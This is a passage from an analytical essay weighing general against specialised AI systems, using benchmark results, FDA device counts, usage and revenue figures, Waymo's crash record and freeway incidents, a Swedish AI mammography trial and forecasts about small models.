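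Contest programming and mathematics also offer almost unlimited practice, because a computer can test a program or check a formal proof. General models still outperformed specialised ones in both fields. They can be trained on the same problems, and the reasoning they learn helps with many other jobs, so their developers have good reason to pay for a lot of training. They have less reason to pay for training in chess, because skill at chess helps with little else and a cheap program already provides it.

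General models should therefore do best on tasks that draw on written knowledge and where practice also improves performance on other tasks. Specialised models should do best on tasks that have plenty of their own data, a fixed kind of answer and little in common with other tasks. Some jobs include both kinds of task. For a doctor, answering written questions is the first kind, while measuring a tumour on thousands of similar scans is closer to the second.

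### Matching, calling or building a specialist

People who say that a general model can "do" a specialised task may mean that it performs as well as a specialised model, uses one as a tool, or builds one. These claims need different evidence and lead to different forecasts.

A general model matches a specialist if it does equally well on its own, as OpenAI's o3 did against the specialised o1-ioi. In the strictest version of the claim, the two models must also have the same information and a similar cost. Text-based models have beaten specialised ones at filling gaps in databases of facts, for instance, but they had written descriptions of the entries that the specialised models lacked. Where general models match specialists at a similar cost, developers lose one of their main reasons to make specialists.

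When a general model such as Claude succeeds at a task by consulting a specialised system such as the chess engine Stockfish, people have a reason to keep the specialised system, and it may gain more users.

A general model can also build a specialised one, which can then run without it. Rezaee describes MLE-STAR, a system in which a language model finds existing machine-learning programs, tests which parts matter and improves them. Its developers tried it on contests from Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from data, and it earned medals in 64% of them. In an industrial project, a team of AI agents cut the work of preparing data for such models from three weeks to one day.

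This is close to the service that Drexler imagined, which would train a new system whenever no existing one could do a task. Better general models could then increase the number of specialised models by making each one cheaper to develop. But a medal on Kaggle doesn't show how much the language model contributed, since trying many programs and keeping the best would produce some improvement by itself. Researchers could find out by repeating what Tan and colleagues did with the forecasters. They would replace the language model with a simple rule for choosing the next program to try, allow the same amount of computing and count how many medals the system still won.

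## Which kind of system is in use today

A system that does well on tests may have few users, while one that does a single routine job can be in use everywhere. In late 2026, narrow systems are almost certainly more numerous than general ones, but general ones have more than a billion users. The two kinds often earn money inside the same product. Which kind performs best depends on the task, as the test results showed.

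### Number of systems

Nobody has counted the world's AI systems, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) counts 1,614 entries up to June 2026. The FDA authorised 18 of them in 2016 and 335 in 2025. About three-quarters of the entries are for radiology. A typical device alerts doctors to a suspected stroke on a scan or points out polyps during a colonoscopy. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* classes 57.5% of the entries in an earlier version of the list as interpreting images or signals.

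The total overstates the number of products, because a new version of a device can get its own entry. Alshahrani estimates there are 1,195 distinct devices. Aidoc, an Israeli company that makes software for radiologists, has 35 entries for six products. About a quarter of entries are scanners and other imaging equipment that use AI, for example to remove noise from the picture.

Regulation also favours narrow devices. About 96% of the entries went through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Equivalence is easier to show for a program with one defined function. After the FDA authorised a stroke-alert program in 2018, it cleared 85 more devices under the same product code. A general model has no obvious predecessor, so the list partly reflects what is easy to get authorised.

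At least one FDA-authorised device probably uses a language model, although *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that none used generative AI or a large language model as of September 2026. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The company advertises an app that uses language models, and the law firm Steptoe identifies the cleared device as that app. Innolitics is more cautious in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), because the FDA's public record doesn't mention a language model and the company's announcement might be about a later version.

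Patients report glucose readings and symptoms to UpDoc by voice or text, and its language model probably turns them into structured data. A fixed algorithm, rather than the model, then calculates the dose within limits that the patient's doctor has set. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug-dose calculators, so even this device counts as a narrow product with a general component.

The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* doesn't yet mark devices that use general models. In notes to the list, the agency asks manufacturers for enough information to identify these devices in future. But even if a hundred entries contained a general model, they would make up only 6% of the list.

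The list is a much worse guide to the AI that people use for their health. McCarty (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* that generative AI has largely stayed outside the FDA's oversight. In August, the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. Steptoe notes that the FDA has authorised no AI device for mental health, although "therapy/companionship" came first in Harvard Business Review's 2025 ranking of uses for generative AI. Millions of people can therefore use one chatbot for a medical purpose without the chatbot appearing on the list.

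Large online services have many narrow systems too. Uber's engineers reported in *From Predictive to Generative* (2024) that the company had more than 5,000 machine-learning models in production, for tasks such as estimating arrival times, ranking restaurants and detecting fraud.

### Users, predictions and computing power

General systems have spread quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. By September, OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), though this "collective" total may include products other than ChatGPT. Google's Gemini app reached one billion monthly users in October, 350 million more than a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The OpenAI and Gemini figures can't be added because one is weekly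 and the other monthly, and many people use both.

Recommendation and ranking systems still reach more people. Meta reported that over 3.5 billion people a day used at least one of its apps in late 2025, and specialised models choose most of what those people see. Few companies publish how many predictions such models make, but Facebook's engineers wrote in 2019 that theirs made more than 200 trillion a day. Facebook had about 1.5 billion daily users at the time, so its models made some 130,000 predictions per person per day. A prediction might be an estimate of whether somebody would click on a particular post.

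Rijo reports that other companies' programs were exchanging nearly 32 billion tokens a minute with Google's models in autumn 2026. That is about 46 trillion a day, less than a quarter of Facebook's count from seven years earlier.

General systems may well lead if use is measured by computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that a ranking prediction takes 10 million operations and a token takes 100 billion. Facebook's daily predictions would then need 2 × 10²¹ operations and Google's daily tokens 4.6 × 10²⁴, or 2,300 times as many. General systems clearly lead in the number of people who deliberately open an AI system to ask it for something. Specialised systems lead in the number of people reached and probably in the number of predictions.

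### Revenue

Anthropic, which sells access to general models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $25 billion a quarter in July. Google's "Search and other" business brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

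Most of the search money comes from advertising, which depends heavily on specialised prediction. In a simplified version of an advertising auction, the service ranks each advertisement by

expected revenue = *b* × *p*

where *b* is what the advertiser will pay for a click and *p* is the predicted chance of one. An advertiser who offers $2 with a 1% chance of a click is worth 2 cents per showing, and one who offers 50 cents with a 5% chance is worth 2.5 cents. The second one wins, and if the model had misjudged *p*, Google would have lost money on the choice. It makes this kind of choice an enormous number of times a day.

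But Google Search also uses general models to write answers. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits the company's AI investments for growth in searches, which were rising at their fastest rate in five years. How much of the $63 billion comes from each kind of system?

One way to decide is to ask how much revenue would disappear without each system. If *R* is revenue with both, the contribution of system A is

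*R* − *R*(without A)

Suppose the business earns $100 with both systems, $10 without the specialised ranking and $80 without the general model. If each system's contribution is the amount lost by removing it, the ranking contributes $90 and the general model $20, which adds up to more than the business earns. The contributions overlap because the two systems depend on each other, so there is no single correct way to split the money. Google doesn't publish the figures that even this rough method would need.

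Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.71 billion, largely because of demand for AI. But customers can run either kind of system on rented chips, so cloud revenue doesn't show which kind they use either.

Specialised systems probably still support more revenue than general ones, but most of the recent growth seems to come from general models. Google's quarterly search revenue grew by 12% over the year, or about $6.8 billion. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, an increase more than twice as large.

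### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the best-known narrow system that works without a person in charge. Its cars gave more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance.

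Chance is unlikely to explain the result over that many miles. The comparison with human drivers is weaker, because Waymo did the analysis itself and chooses where its cars drive. The result therefore depends on how well it matched the human drivers to the same kinds of road. The record is also too short to conclude much about deaths. Roughly 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so one would expect only about three deaths in 270 million miles of ordinary driving.

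On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

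A human driver knows from life outside the car why police officers block a road. The incident could therefore illustrate the limits of a system trained only on driving, much like Drexler's example of a ball rolling into the street. It could also have had a more ordinary cause, such as an outdated map. Either way, a narrow system can have a very good average record and still fail badly in a rare situation, and regulators may care more about the failure.

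### AI-supported mammography

Few medical AI devices have evidence as good as Waymo's crash statistics. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices then on the FDA's list to registered prospective trials, and three had trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a strong exception to this lack of evidence. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard reading or a reading with AI support. The AI program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

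Gommers and colleagues (2026) gave the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening caught:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
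|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were no more common with AI, and interim results had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading work.

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Interval cancers fell by only 11, which was not statistically significant. Some of the additional cancers would presumably have shown up after the two-year follow-up, so finding them early may have helped, but others might never have caused harm. The trial is good evidence that the program lets fewer radiologists find more cancers, but weaker evidence that it saves lives.

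It also compared a radiologist using a specialised program with two radiologists, and did not test a general model. But hospitals can buy a system that has been through a large trial even if a better one is conceivable. This gives an established narrow product an advantage that a rival's better test score won't quickly remove.

### Specialised products rebuilt on broader models

Some of the best-known specialised products now run on a broader model. Aidoc used to offer separate programs for separate findings. According to Calcalist, the FDA has cleared an Aidoc system that uses one foundation model, CARE, to look for 14 urgent conditions on abdominal CT scans. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures $150M to accelerate clinical-grade CARE* reports that the company will move all its models to CARE and hopes to cover 90% of clinically relevant diseases within three years.

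CARE is broad within medicine but is no use for drafting a lease, so this is a move from very narrow to less narrow. It also shows a weakness of using the number of systems to measure how much specialised AI is used. If one program replaces 14, the count falls by 13 even if doctors use the new program more than they used the old ones.

Recommendation has changed more fundamentally. Older systems learn a separate list of numbers for every video, and those numbers mean little until enough people have watched it. In *PLUM* (2025), researchers at Google describe how they adapted Gemini, a general language model, to recommend YouTube videos:

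1. They turn a video's content into a vector **x** and describe it with a short code. Starting from **r**₀ = **x**, they pick the entry **c**₁ closest to **r**₀ from a first codebook, subtract it, and pick the entry closest to the remainder from a second codebook. In general, **r**ₗ = **r**ₗ₋₁ − **c**ₗ. The numbers of the chosen entries become the video's ID.
2. They add these ID numbers to the model's vocabulary and continue its training on descriptions of videos and on records of what people watched.
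3. They fine-tune the model to predict the ID of the next video a person will watch.

Similar videos tend to have IDs that begin the same way, so the model can make a sensible guess about a video nobody has seen yet. Three codebooks of 256 entries each would allow almost 17 million different IDs. Recommending a video becomes much the same task as predicting the next word. The system starts from a general model instead of a specialised one, but the product still only recommends videos.

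Waymo has made a similar change. In 2024 its researchers presented EMMA, an experimental driving model built from Gemini. It took in camera images and wrote out the car's planned path as text. Training it jointly on planning, spotting objects and mapping the road improved all three. But it could handle only a few images at a time, did not use the car's laser and radar sensors, and needed a lot of computing power.

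Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a compromise between general and task-specific systems. A fast component combines the data from all the sensors, and a slower model, trained with Gemini's help, interprets unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. Waymo runs large versions in data centres and uses them to train smaller ones that fit in the car. The general model supplies knowledge of the world that driving records lack, while the car keeps its specialised sensors and software. The freeway incidents happened after Waymo described this design, so general knowledge hasn't yet solved the problem of rare situations.

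### Predictions of a return to small models

Several businesses forecast that companies will move from large general models to small specialised ones. In April 2025 the research firm Gartner, which sells advice on buying technology, predicted that by 2027 organisations would use small task-specific models at least three times as much as general language models. Whether this comes true may depend on how use is measured. If each prediction by a ranking model counts as one use, the forecast was probably already true when Gartner published it, but it looks unlikely to come true if use is measured in tokens or spending.

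Shane Eleniak, the product chief of the broadband technology company Calix, told Mills (2026), in *Bigger AI models aren't always better*, that network faults call for a specialist. Calix has an interest in this argument because it has released a model for communications work and plans to launch narrower ones in 2027. Eleniak's reasoning is still plausible for this kind of work, where the data comes from one piece of equipment and a small model can run nearby. He expects a mix of central and local systems.

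The most useful evidence for the forecast comes from Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), a July 2026 Financial Times analysis that the newspaper Al Bayan republished in Arabic as *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟* ("Do smaller AI models threaten the big technology companies?"). They warn that specialised models said to match the leading general models had usually matched the previous generation.

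Harvey, a legal AI company, worked with Fireworks AI to retrain Kimi 2.6, a cheap Chinese model, on its own correct answers to legal tasks. The model's results improved by almost 40%, matching the leading models at one-eleventh of the cost. But a few days before the results came out, Anthropic had released a new Opus model that regained the lead, though Harvey's model was still cheaper.

The investment firm Bridgewater did better by working with Thinking Machines, an AI company, to fine-tune an open Qwen model on how its investors approach problems. Bridgewater's experts had first written instructions for leading general models, but accuracy stayed below 80%. The fine-tuned model reached 85%, with nearly 30% fewer errors than the leading models, at a fourteenth of the cost. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think this lead could last longer because it comes from private knowledge that other developers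 can't get. They also point out that the big AI companies now hire experts to put similar knowledge into their own training data.

The companies involved chose to publicise these two successes, so they can't show how many firms are doing the same. The surveys are older and suggest no wider shift to small or specialised models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in its 2024 survey of 600 American business technology buyers that only 9% of the models they had in production were fine-tuned. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, found that the smallest open models were losing share among the open models its customers used. Neither source is neutral or complete. OpenRouter's data leaves out small models that firms run on their own computers, and those firms are the most likely to have specialised. There is no good evidence yet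 of a general return to small models, but there is also no good count of how many are in use.

### Which measure each position needs

Drexler's argument from the history of technology is strongest if we count systems. Medical devices and Uber's models look much like the collection of task-specific products he described. His larger claim, that general capability would come from such a collection, also requires the narrow systems to cover most kinds of work between them without relying on a general model. But the products people now use for unfamiliar requests are mostly general.

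The argument from the human precedent depends on general systems performing best across a wide range of work. Its supporters can also cite the billion people who use chatbots, but chatbots can be popular for their convenience rather than their performance. Ngo's forecast was about AI that can do essentially all human cognitive work, so neither number is a direct test of it.

Goldfeder and colleagues judge systems by how well they perform at equal cost. Large numbers of narrow systems wouldn't prove them right, since a weak program can be common because it is cheap. Bridgewater's result is closer to the evidence they need, though its specialized model began as a general one.

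That last fact fits Barnett's view, which predicts that numerous specialised products will run on general models from a few developers, and that those developers will earn much of the money. YouTube's recommender and Waymo's cars fit the first part of this prediction fairly well, but most of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list show no sign of a general model underneath. Bridgewater also used an open model that it could download, so widespread adaptation of a model need not earn its original developer much money. A register of the base model behind every AI product would test Barnett's view better than any of the present figures, but nobody publishes one.
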